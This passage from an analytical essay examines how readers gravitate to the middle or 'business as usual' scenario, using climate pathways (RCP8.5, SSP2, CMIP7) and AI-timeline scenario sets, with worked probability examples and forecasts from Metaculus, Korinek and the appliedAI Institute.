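The next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), had four scenarios. Each is named after its radiative forcing in watts per square metre, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. In the original design, RCP8.5 passed 8.5 watts in 2100 and kept rising, RCP6 and RCP4.5 levelled off after 2100, and the lowest pathway peaked at around 3 watts and then declined.

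The IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios*, the report of the expert meeting that designed the set, gives the reasons for choosing four pathways. Two would have left nothing between high and low, and a large number would have taken too much computing time. The designers also wanted an even number, because it "avoids the natural inclination to select the intermediate case as the 'best estimate'". The planners gave the same warning, and both groups took the inclination for granted.

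The IPCC had asked for "benchmark" scenarios, but the RCP designers preferred "representative" because "benchmark" suggests a special status. They wrote that no RCP was a best guess or the most plausible projection. Carbon dioxide emissions in RCP8.5 were at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. The designers warned against treating such percentiles as probabilities, since many of the published scenarios shared specifications from the same comparison exercises.

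### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Many readers adopted a single pathway anyway, the highest one. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". A review by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) likewise found the description widespread in scientific and popular writing. In the newsletter post *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of the scenario, puts the number of studies that rely on RCP8.5 and later high scenarios in the tens of thousands. *Emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020), published in *Nature*, told researchers to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome.

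The contents of the set probably explain much of this. RCP8.5 was the only pathway that the designers classed simply as rising. In the other three, forcing eventually levelled off or declined, as one would expect if governments acted on climate change. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011), a review of the field, found that writers often sort scenarios into possible, probable and preferable futures. A reader who saw the three lower RCPs as futures that governments might aim for had only RCP8.5 left as the probable one. But emissions without climate policy need not be as high as in RCP8.5, and in most published scenarios without such policy they were lower. "Business as usual" can mean "no new climate policy" or "what we should expect", and readers can easily confuse the two. The modellers who built RCP8.5 described it in 2011 as a kind of business-as-usual case.

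Researchers also had practical reasons to use RCP8.5. The designers told modelling centres that were short of computing time to run the highest and lowest pathways first, then RCP4.5, and RCP6 last, so anyone studying floods or crop yields had plenty of RCP8.5 simulations to work with. Strong forcing also makes the effects of climate change easier to distinguish from natural variation. A researcher could sensibly choose RCP8.5 for either reason without believing it was likely, but a newspaper reader who saw the results under the heading "business as usual" was unlikely to know that.

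Not everyone accepted the criticism. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) replied to the *Nature* comment in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. He complained that an opinion article dismissive of the need for rapid emission cuts had already drawn on an earlier piece by Hausfather with a similar argument. In *BAU wow wow*, on the blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not find the point very substantive.

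In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that it agreed with total historical emissions to within 1 per cent and was the best match of the four pathways out to mid-century under current and stated policies. Under the International Energy Agency's projection of policies then in force, cumulative emissions to 2050 fell between two of the pathways, with RCP8.5 about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide too high and RCP4.5 about 386 billion tonnes too low. RCP8.5's closer fit is a reason to use it for 2050 if one has to use an RCP, but a much weaker reason to expect the warming it produces by 2100, which depends on a dramatic expansion of coal use.

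RCP8.5 was at the top of the range, so position cannot explain any of this. Continuity fits much better. Schwalm and his colleagues chose the pathway closest to emissions so far, much as the participants in Goodwin's experiment seem to have followed the scenario that matched the latest demand figure. The label fits too, but it is hard to say whether people chose RCP8.5 because others called it business as usual or gave that name to a pathway they were already using.

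The even number of pathways may have worked in the narrow sense the designers intended, because the argument was never about people treating RCP4.5 or RCP6 as the best estimate. But readers still wanted a reference, and when the designers gave them none, many took the most extreme pathway. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) finds that RCP8.5's successor has about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than today's policies would produce. He attributes roughly 0.7°C of that gap to real progress in cutting emissions and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely. Readers who had settled on an intermediate pathway would probably have been less wrong about where emissions were heading. This is the strongest case against relying on an even number, since readers without a middle scenario still want a forecast and can choose a worse one.

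### "Middle of the Road"

The next generation of climate scenarios used five storylines about society, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Their designers arranged them on two axes, how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. They placed four storylines towards the corners, with names such as "regional rivalry" and "fossil-fuelled development", and put the fifth, SSP2, in the centre and named it "Middle of the Road". A set built on two axes can therefore still have a middle, because designers can add a scenario where the axes cross.

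Modellers combined the storylines with levels of forcing, which gave the scenarios names like SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5. SSP2 has since become something of a default. In Hausfather's list of the newest climate scenarios, four of the seven use SSP2, one each uses SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5, and none uses SSP4. This does not mean that the modellers consider SSP2 the most likely future. A team comparing climate policies needs background assumptions about population and income, and unremarkable ones keep attention on the policies. Modelling teams also reused the SSPs because detailed figures for them already existed.

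The defaults can change substantially, however. A 2024 update raised SSP2's projected population for 2100 by about a billion, to 9.9 billion, so anyone who had treated the old figure as a forecast because it came from the middle storyline would have had to raise it by more than a tenth. SSP2 cannot show which explanation is right either, because it is in the centre, is named "Middle of the Road", and assumes that current trends broadly continue.

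### A medium scenario that is not in the middle

In April 2026 the scientists who coordinate scenarios for the world's climate models published a new set for the seventh round of their joint simulations, known as CMIP7. They dropped the even number and brought back the word "medium". Hausfather ran the final emissions through a simple climate model, with these results:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 |
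| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large carbon removals | 384 | 1.7°C |
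| Very Low | Return to about 1.5°C after a small overshoot | 310 | 1.6°C |

Medium is second from the top in both columns of figures, and the middle scenario, with three on either side, is Medium-to-Low. A reader who goes by position should therefore expect 2.3°C of warming, while one who goes by name should expect 2.9°C. A reader who expects today's policies to continue should also choose Medium, which keeps them. Unlike the earlier sets, this one separates position from name and continuity, though it doesn't separate those two from each other.

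It also shows how much the middle depends on the other scenarios. Medium's emissions are roughly comparable to those of SSP2-4.5, which was third of the five main scenarios in the previous round. The designers have since lowered the top of the range and included more scenarios with deep cuts, so a similar emissions path is now near the top.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and say that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario. They give no probabilities, because these would depend on judgements that the research community does not widely share. They expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, since both are close to the limits of what is plausible. Readers therefore have some reason not to take either end of this set as the forecast, but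 the paper gives them no basis for choosing among the five scenarios in between.

Medium still gets special treatment. Van Vuuren and colleagues call it a benchmark, a word the RCP designers avoided. They also ask modelling groups that calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions to run Medium a second time with fixed concentrations, and they give the same extra run lower priority for High and Low. A user who finds more simulations of Medium than of any other scenario could easily conclude that it is the main one, whatever Van Vuuren and colleagues write about likelihood.

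The new set deals with RCP8.5's history more directly. Its designers judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. They also write that High is clearly not a business-as-usual scenario, because it requires a deep break with current trends. Pielke expects some people to ignore this statement.

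He uses the set more carefully than someone who simply adopts the middle scenario. In July 2026 he quoted the warning about Medium, then proposed the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium, or 2.3 to 3.0°C by his figures, as the equivalent of a baseline. He compared both scenarios with other projections and found that Medium was higher than the others for current policies, while Medium-to-Low was near the bottom of those that assume countries keep their pledges. Even if one disagrees with his choice, these comparisons are evidence separate from the scenarios' position in the set. He still wanted a reference, and because the designers would not name a likely range, he worked one out himself.

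Even if readers knew which emissions path the world would follow, they would not know how much it would warm. Hausfather's 5 to 95 per cent range for Medium in 2100 is 2.2 to 3.9°C, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, a summary from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), also notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 at the high end of the new set.

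The first model runs took place in spring 2026, so most of the studies that will use these scenarios have yet to appear. Someone could then count how many use each scenario as the reference and note what they call it. If most researchers choose Medium, a scenario's position in the set is probably not the main reason for their choice. If they shift towards Medium-to-Low, someone would have to check whether they chose it for its position or because governments had started to follow that path.

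## How much probability the middle branch carries

The newest climate scenarios were published without probabilities, so nobody can calculate how often a reader who picks the middle one would be right. For AI timelines, anyone who assigns a probability to each arrival date can calculate this. Invented probabilities are enough to show how picking the middle scenario can go wrong.

When the education ministry official treats the middle branch as the forecast, she might mean that it is more likely than either of the others, that AI will probably arrive within it, or that AI will arrive close to its date. The first claim can be true while the other two are false, so how much the middle branch misleads her depends on which claim she relies on.

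### An invented forecast with one peak

The mode, median and mean are three common ways to reduce a range of possible dates to one. The mode is the most likely arrival date. The median is the date by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probability. The three are the same in a symmetrical bell curve, but forecasts of when AI will arrive are usually lopsided, because it cannot arrive earlier than today and could arrive many decades from now.

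A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape. It puts the bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time, so AI is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. Suppose the median is 6 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. There is then about a two-thirds chance that AI arrives between 2.2 and 16.3 years from now. The probability that it arrives within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/6)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 3 years, ln(3/6) is −0.69, which gives 24.4 per cent. For 10 years, ln(10/6) is 0.51, which gives 69.5 per cent. Subtracting one from the other gives the medium branch:

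| Branch | Years until arrival | Probability | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Under 3 | 24.4% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 3 to 10 | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Long | Over 10 | 30.5% | No fixed length |

The official would be right to say that the medium branch is the most likely, but if she expects AI to arrive within it, she has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong. If she budgets for AI to arrive on the median date, 6 years from now, there is only about a 13 per cent chance that it arrives within a year of that date.

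The mode and the mean are both far from the median. The mode is 2.2 years, which is in the short branch, and there is a 21 per cent chance of arrival within a year of that point. The mean is 9.9 years, almost in the long branch, because a small chance of very late arrival pulls the average up.

The medium branch is the most likely only because it covers seven years. On average, a year in the short branch is more likely than a year in the medium branch. Dividing the same forecast at 5 and 10 years instead of 3 and 10 would give the short, medium and long branches 43, 27 and 30 per cent. The medium branch would then be the least likely, although it would still contain the median.

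### More branches at either end

Suppose a reviewer objects that the long branch lumps 11 years together with 60, and the authors split it into three. Or suppose another reviewer wants more detail about the next few years, and they split the short branch instead. The forecast is the same lognormal one each time:

| Branches, in years | Middle branch | Its probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3, 3–10, over 10 | 3–10 | 45% |
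| Under 3, 3–10, 10–20, 20–40, over 40 | 10–20 | 19% |
| Under 1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–10, over 10 | 2–3 | 11% |

After the first reviewer's complaint, an official who always takes the middle branch would plan for AI to arrive in 10 to 20 years, and after the second's she would plan for 2 to 3 years. Her plans would change even though the median is still 6 years and nobody has learned anything new about AI. If only one slow branch were split off, for arrival after more than 20 years, she would have two inner branches to choose between, one more than twice as likely as the other.

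Sets of single dates have the same weakness. Adding 2070 and 2100 to the official's set to accommodate sceptics would make 2050 the middle date, even if the authors believed in neither new date.

### An invented forecast with two peaks

Suppose the short branch carries 45 per cent of the probability, the medium 15 and the long 40. Someone might assign these probabilities if she thought AI companies would either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. The short branch accounts for the first 45 points, so the halfway mark comes 5 points into the medium branch. The median is therefore in the least likely branch, and a reader who expects AI to arrive there has an 85 per cent chance of being wrong.

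This median is also unstable. If the forecaster moves 6 points from the long branch to the short one, the short branch holds 51 per cent and therefore contains the median. If she moves 11 points the other way, the median falls in the long branch. In the lognormal example, moving the median out of the medium branch would take a shift of about 20 points. Someone who revises her estimates every few months could easily move 6 points after one disappointing product launch.

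### Why AI timelines might have this shape

Benjamin Todd makes the best-known argument for a similar view in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd thinks AGI is most likely to arrive while the computing power and the number of researchers devoted to AI are growing fastest. By his figures, the total computing power for training and running AI now triples every year. He thinks this can last until at least 2028 but not much beyond 2030.

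Todd's main reason is the supply of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up around half of its most advanced capacity. Production of AI chips has grown much faster than total chip production because it was taking capacity from mobile phones. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories. Those need lithography machines from a single company, ASML, and Todd thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might support only 20 per cent more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30 per cent more efficient every year, total computing power grows by a little over 50 per cent a year instead of tripling.

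Electricity is another limit. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, so a further tenfold increase would take 40 per cent or more. The supply of researchers cannot keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and each improvement in algorithms tends to be harder to find than the last. Todd concludes that progress that used to take two years might take three to five once chips become scarce, and five to seven if the growth of the workforce also slows dramatically. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by 2028–2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls substantially.

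Falling yearly odds are enough to produce the two-peak table. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has an 18 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next three years if it has not arrived already, and a 4.4 per cent chance in each year after that. The branches then carry 45, 15 and 40 per cent. A chart of the yearly probabilities would have no second peak, because no later year is likelier than any of the next three. The long branch gets 40 per cent because it has no end date and includes all the remaining probability, not because AI is especially likely to arrive in some later decade, as a reader might assume.

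### Objections to an empty middle

A slowdown also delays projects that were nearly finished. Suppose AI companies are two years from AGI at today's pace when growth slows in 2030. On Todd's figures, they would reach it between 2033 and 2037, which is where a medium branch usually goes. The middle is nearly empty only if there are few futures in which the companies just miss. That depends on how much work remains, which cannot be inferred from the supply of chips. Todd's long scenario does rest on a separate obstacle, which is that AI masters clearly defined tasks but cannot do the ill-defined, drawn-out work that most professional jobs involve.

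The size of the slowdown is uncertain too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of this task length. From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled every seven months. At that rate, a system five doublings short of some goal would need about three years to reach it. At half that rate it would need about six, which leads to the medium branch rather than to decades of waiting. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on computing power to slow the trend only "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference.

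The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own software research so much that more chips are hardly necessary. The chance of that happening before 2030 would add to the short branch's probability, and the chance of it happening a few years later would add to the medium branch's. Todd also concedes that the shortages might not last. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. If AI were earning trillions, TSMC could invest far more than the $150 billion it has spent over the past five years.

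Todd's scenarios have changed along these lines. The March 2025 version of his article gave roughly even odds to two scenarios, AGI by about 2030 or a marked slowdown. It mentioned that a gradual slowdown or a conflict over Taiwan could push AGI into the early 2030s, but did not make this a separate scenario. The October 2026 version has three. Barring a major pause, Todd gives 40 per cent to a fast scenario, 30 per cent to a medium one that ends before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else, including a long one. If the fast scenario fails, the medium one has half of the remaining probability, so the middle still carries substantial weight. He adds that these figures can move by 25 points depending on the day. Moving only 15 points from medium to long would bring back the two peaks, so they remain possible under his estimates.

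Disagreement among experts is another reason to expect more probability in the middle. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people still disagree so much. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median for AI that could transform the world was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arriving within nine months. An average over many people with spreads like his would probably have no deep gap in the 2030s, whereas an average over two confident camps, one at 2029 and the other at 2050, would have one.

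The argument about chips and researchers is a good reason to expect the yearly odds to fall after about 2030, but a much weaker reason to think the medium branch is the least likely of the three.

### A check against one public forecast

Since 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus has collected predictions on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The system must meet several criteria. The first, according to Manifold's copy of the question, is reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to identify it as a machine.

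About 1,900 people had made forecasts by October 2026. At that point, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by late March 2028 and a three-in-four chance by October 2036. Measured in years from October 2026, these dates compare with the invented forecasts as follows:

| Forecast | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
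| Invented, one peak | 3.1 years | 6.0 years | 11.8 years |
| Invented, 18% then 4.4% a year | 1.4 years | 5.2 years | 20.6 years |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 1.4 years | 4.0 years | 10.0 years |

The early part of the Metaculus forecast matches the two-peak example almost exactly. The later part does not, because the Metaculus forecasters put most of the remaining probability within ten years, not twenty. Dividing their forecast at 3 and 10 years, and using a smooth curve to fill in the values between the published dates, gives the short, medium and long branches roughly 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The medium branch contains the median and has more than twice the 15 per cent it has in the two-peak example. The short branch is still slightly likelier, so an official who took the medium branch as the likeliest would be wrong, though not by much. On this forecast, AI would arrive outside the medium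 branch about two times in three.

The three published dates don't fully determine the shape of the probability distribution. For example, a quarter of the probability lies between March 2028 and November 2030, but it could be spread evenly or bunched at one end. Combining 1,900 forecasts can also hide gaps in individual ones. If many forecasters each expected success either soon or not for decades, but disagreed about when "soon" ends, the combined curve could still look smooth.

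### When a plan needs a single date

The official has good reason to use the median as the date in her budget. Moving her date one year later adds a year to her error if AI has already arrived by the old date, and removes a year if it arrives after the new one. At the median those chances are equal, so she cannot reduce her average error by moving the date in either direction. In the lognormal example, a plan for the median of 6 years misses by 6.8 years on average, compared with 7.6 for the mean and 7.9 for the mode. The same reasoning applies when the distribution has two peaks, even though the median then falls in the least likely branch. It holds only if planning for a date a year too early does as much harm as planning for one a year too late, which may not be true for a ministry.

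A medium branch built around a median gives a reader a fair date if the median is well supported. Medians in this field depend heavily on definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median year of 2050 for AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That figure assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Including the other 20 per cent would move the even-odds date some years past 2050.

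Medians also change over time. The Metaculus median was July 2032 in August 2025, and by October 2026 it had moved about 20 months earlier. If a timeline set gives the question and date for its median, the official can look up the current figure before she fixes the budget. She would then have a reason to plan for the middle date other than its position between the other two.

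## How short, medium and long AI timeline sets invite a middle reading

The education official's set has only three dates. Published sets also have names, explanations and sometimes probabilities, which can draw a reader to the middle scenario or give her a reason to avoid it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, published an early example in December 2023 in *F&D*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

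### A baseline of 20 years

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) asked economic policymakers to test their plans against three scenarios. In "business as usual", AI automates some cognitive work, and displaced workers move into jobs that are more productive on average. In the "baseline" scenario, AI improves gradually until, after 20 years, it can do all human work. In the "aggressive" scenario, the same happens in five years.

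Korinek described himself as highly uncertain and gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the baseline's probability could be anywhere from just over 10 to just under 80 per cent. A reader who takes the 20-year baseline as Korinek's forecast is relying only on the word "baseline" and the scenario's place in the list. Korinek warned policymakers against planning for a single scenario.

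The two dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh (2024) write in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a later version of the research behind the article, that their two AGI scenarios span his range. The 20-year baseline is therefore the latest date Hinton gave, and no scenario represents the middle of his range, 12 or 13 years. The baseline is the middle scenario only because Korinek also included one without AGI.

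Korinek may not have meant "most likely" by "baseline". He and Suh also use the word for the simplest version of their economic model, before they add complications such as scarce minerals or automated research. Economists often use "baseline" for the version they go on to vary, and the aggressive scenario is a faster copy of the baseline one. But officials are used to base cases that are forecasts.

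The middle scenario also ends in a collapse in wages, as the short one does, rather than in an outcome between the two extremes. Korinek and Suh treat work as many small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computers improve, machines take over harder tasks and people move on to those that remain. In the business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh assume that there is no hardest task, so people never run out of work and wages keep rising. They assume that there is one in both AGI scenarios, and wages collapse when machines can do it.

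An official who settles on 20 years as a compromise between "never" and "five years" has accepted the assumption that makes wages collapse, and just expects the collapse 15 years later. In Wack's terms, the baseline and the aggressive scenario are different outcomes in the same world, and business as usual is a different world. Most of what matters to a finance ministry changes between the first scenario and the middle one, even though the set looks like a single line from slow to fast.

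Korinek and Suh's paper has a fourth scenario, which the magazine article leaves out. In it, AI soon automates a great deal of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once businesses have built up enough capital to make labour scarce again. Because this scenario begins fast and then slows, it has no obvious place between any two of the others. A reader who saw all four would have found it harder to pick a middle, although she would still have had the word "baseline" as a guide.

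### The label and the dates since 2023

Korinek soon dropped the label. In October 2024 he gave a lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials. The slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, list the same three scenarios, again with a probability of more than 10 per cent each, but the middle one is now "AGI within 20 years" and the fast one "AGI within 3-5 years". Both descriptions literally include AGI in four years, though Korinek explains that by the middle one he means gradual progress over two decades.

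Korinek's newest set of scenarios has no date for AGI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describes modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. Its model uses assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it replaces workers to calculate AI's effect on the economy. In 2030, GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and state that they are not predictions.

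Substantial change is the middle scenario by rank, but its growth figure is much closer to the lowest, 1.6 per cent, than to the highest, 32 per cent. Wack's oil manager arrived at $30 whether he picked the middle price or averaged the outer two. A finance ministry using Korinek's newest set would get about 17 per cent by averaging the outer two, twice the figure in the middle scenario.

The name "extreme" probably puts readers off a scenario, as "aggressive" did in 2023. Neither word indicates how likely a scenario is, but a cautious official would find it hard to defend a budget based on a scenario with either name. Authors can steer readers towards the middle scenario, even without naming it, by giving the outer ones names that sound unreasonable.

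Korinek and colleagues compare their middle scenario with forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. For the extreme scenario, they cite research on AGI-driven growth, including Korinek's own scenarios of 2023 and 2024, which had AGI as their baseline. The older and newer sets are compatible because the new one ends in 2030, when a 20-year path from 2023 would be only about a third complete. Even in the extreme scenario, AI performs just under half of today's cognitive work by then. Readers can therefore learn little from a middle scenario about what its author expects in the long run, because a set that ends earlier can have a much milder middle.

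Counting from publication in 2023, the aggressive scenario puts AGI at the end of 2028 and the baseline puts it at the end of 2043. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a nearly three-in-four chance that the first general AI system would arrive by the middle of 2036, making it closer to the aggressive date than to the baseline. A reader who adopted the baseline would have been planning for a date that those forecasters consider late.

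The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would have told her the opposite, since their median of 2050 is seven years after Korinek's baseline. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The Metaculus question is about a system that passes a list of tests, which is probably an easier standard than Korinek's "all human work tasks". The more recent *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the AI Futures Project forecasters' dates slightly earlier. The forecasts disagree on whether 2043 is too late or too early, but none gives a reason to plan for it just because it was once the middle of three scenarios.

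### Three speeds, with probabilities

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, gives the official much more to work with. The German institute published it in March 2026 and last updated the online version on 6 August. It covers 36 months and has three branches, which the institute calls projections and describes as "differentiated solely by the speed of capability progress". It treats policy, adoption and public reaction as consequences of that speed. This is a single-axis set by design, and it includes a description of schools in each branch:

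| Branch | AI capabilities | Probability | Schools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Improve only marginally | 5% | Most students write with AI, and tools for detecting it are unreliable |
| Continued Pace | Improve at about the pace of recent years | 50% | Traditional exams lose their meaning, and universities try oral ones |
| Accelerated Pace | Compound rapidly, perhaps with sudden jumps | 45% | Educators have to ask what schools should still teach |

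The official can see at once that Continued Pace is the most likely branch, at 50%. If she therefore trains teachers to run oral exams and ignores Accelerated Pace, she leaves out a branch with a 45% probability. There is a 50% chance that Continued Pace is the wrong branch, and if it is, there is a 90% chance that progress will be faster than she planned for.

An official who pictures the centre of the middle branch, Continued Pace, is picturing slower progress than the institute's own median. With futures ordered from slowest to fastest, Plateau takes up the first 5 points of probability, so the median falls 45 points into Continued Pace's 50, close to the border with Accelerated Pace.

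The institute describes Plateau as the generally accepted lower boundary and writes that no major expert predicts stagnation. Without Plateau, the set would have two branches of almost equal weight, and Continued Pace would be the slow one. Including Plateau puts Continued Pace in the middle, even though hardly anyone expects Plateau to happen. This may influence readers in the way Simonson's out-of-stock battery changed students' choices although they could not buy it. The institute has a good reason to include Plateau, because it shows the least that planners should prepare for, and readers can judge from the 5 per cent weight how seriously to take it.

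In the full study, the appliedAI Institute calls its probabilities "a decision aid" rather than precise forecasts, and it tells organisations to prepare for both of the likelier branches. In summing up, it also writes, "We expect continued progress (P2) as the baseline", where P2 is Continued Pace. The institute has therefore named a base case, so a reader who takes Continued Pace as the forecast is following its stated view rather than choosing the middle scenario by default. She may still overlook the other branches, which together have a 45 per cent probability.

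The institute set the probabilities by judgement, not by formula. It considered four things that could change the speed of progress: new designs for AI systems, AI that works independently, the automation of AI research, and robotics. Plateau gets only 5 per cent because all four would have to stall at once. Accelerated Pace gets 45 per cent partly because AI company leaders expect short timelines and partly because there are signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Continued Pace gets 50 per cent because it extends current trends, and technologies tend to improve steadily, with few sudden jumps. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on continuity. If people overrate whatever resembles the recent past, the institute's experts may have done so too, and we cannot tell from the 50 per cent figure whether they did.

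A five-point lead is also fragile. Moving 3 points from Continued to Accelerated Pace would make the fast branch the likelier one, at 48 to 47. The institute has promised to publish an explanation whenever a probability changes by more than 5 points, so it could reverse the ranking without having to explain it. The figures were the same in August as in March. One event that is supposed to prompt a new estimate is several AI companies reporting that AI writes most of their code, but the institute already reports this of Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can't easily tell how much more such evidence it would take to change the 45 per cent for Accelerated Pace.

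"Continued" is also hard to interpret because people disagree about how fast AI has been improving. The institute extends METR's seven-month doubling of task length to reach two-week tasks by 2029. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. Over 36 months, tasks would become about 35 times longer at the slower rate and about 500 times longer at the faster one. Either rate could reasonably be called the pace of recent years. It is unclear from the institute's descriptions whether the faster rate would count as continued or accelerated, and this uncertainty could easily matter more than a lead of 5 points.

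### What a high share for "moderate" would show

Authors can collect probabilities from other people instead of supplying their own. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this with a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, asking experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The answers may seem to offer a check on the middle reading, because readers who pick the moderate scenario would appear to be right if well-informed people consider it the likeliest.

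Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of experts gives 25 per cent to slow progress, 50 to moderate and 25 to rapid. They could have reached the same figures for different reasons. They may have thought carefully about AI and concluded that moderate progress, as described, has a 50 per cent chance. They may have had no firm view and found the middle scenario the easiest to defend. Or they may have assumed that the people who wrote the survey put their own expectation in the middle.

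The word "moderate" makes them even harder to tell apart. Like "medium", it describes the scenario's position, but it is also a compliment, and people who like to think of their opinions as moderate may be reluctant to put most of their probability anywhere else. If the description of moderate progress is also broad while those of slow and rapid progress are narrow, more of what people already believe will fall under "moderate", for the same reason that the seven-year branch did well in the lognormal example.

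Partition dependence works in the other direction, because it pulls every share towards a third. A share of 50 per cent could therefore be too high because of the scenario's position, too low because of that pull, or about right because the two errors cancel. Superforecasters' good records don't rule out partition dependence, since even leading decision analysts showed it.

Even if experts and the public agreed about the moderate scenario, its middle position could have influenced both groups, because they saw the same three scenarios in the same arrangement. A difference between the groups would be more informative. If experts gave the moderate scenario 30 per cent and the public gave it 50, the arrangement alone could not explain the gap, although the public might respond more strongly to the arrangement.

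A better check is to ask people about AI without showing them any scenarios, and see which scenario their answers resemble. Korinek and colleagues did something close to this. They asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or assist them, and how long someone who lost a job would need to find another. When they fed the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial change scenario.

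The respondents answered questions about AI and work rather than choosing among modest, substantial and extreme change, so the middle position of "substantial" is unlikely to have attracted them. This is the best evidence here that a middle branch can match what people expect for reasons unrelated to its position.

The match is not strong evidence that most people expect substantial change, though. Korinek and colleagues report that views vary widely, and the median may fall between two large groups, as in the two-peak forecast. The median is also taken separately for each question, so there may be no one who gave that whole set of answers. The match also depends on the choice of scenarios. If the set had left out modest change and added something beyond extreme, the same answers would have matched its slowest branch.

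The survey result also gives the middle scenario a prominence it doesn't have elsewhere in the paper. The abstract reports that the median respondent's answers are consistent with substantial change, and reports no similar result for the other two scenarios. An official who remembers one thing from the abstract may well remember that the public expects the middle scenario, and then treat it as the forecast. The American public's expectations about AI might help predict how people will vote or which careers they will choose, but they are weaker evidence of how fast AI will improve.

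### Where the trend falls in the set

The appliedAI Institute's middle branch also continues the current trend, which gives readers a reason to choose it besides its position. Scenario sets about AI capabilities often have the trend in the middle, because an author starts from the current rate of progress and asks what would happen if it slowed down or sped up. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios into trajectories in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has two possibilities slower than the trend and one faster, which puts the trend third out of four.

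| Set | Branches, slow to fast | Middle | Closest to the recent past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
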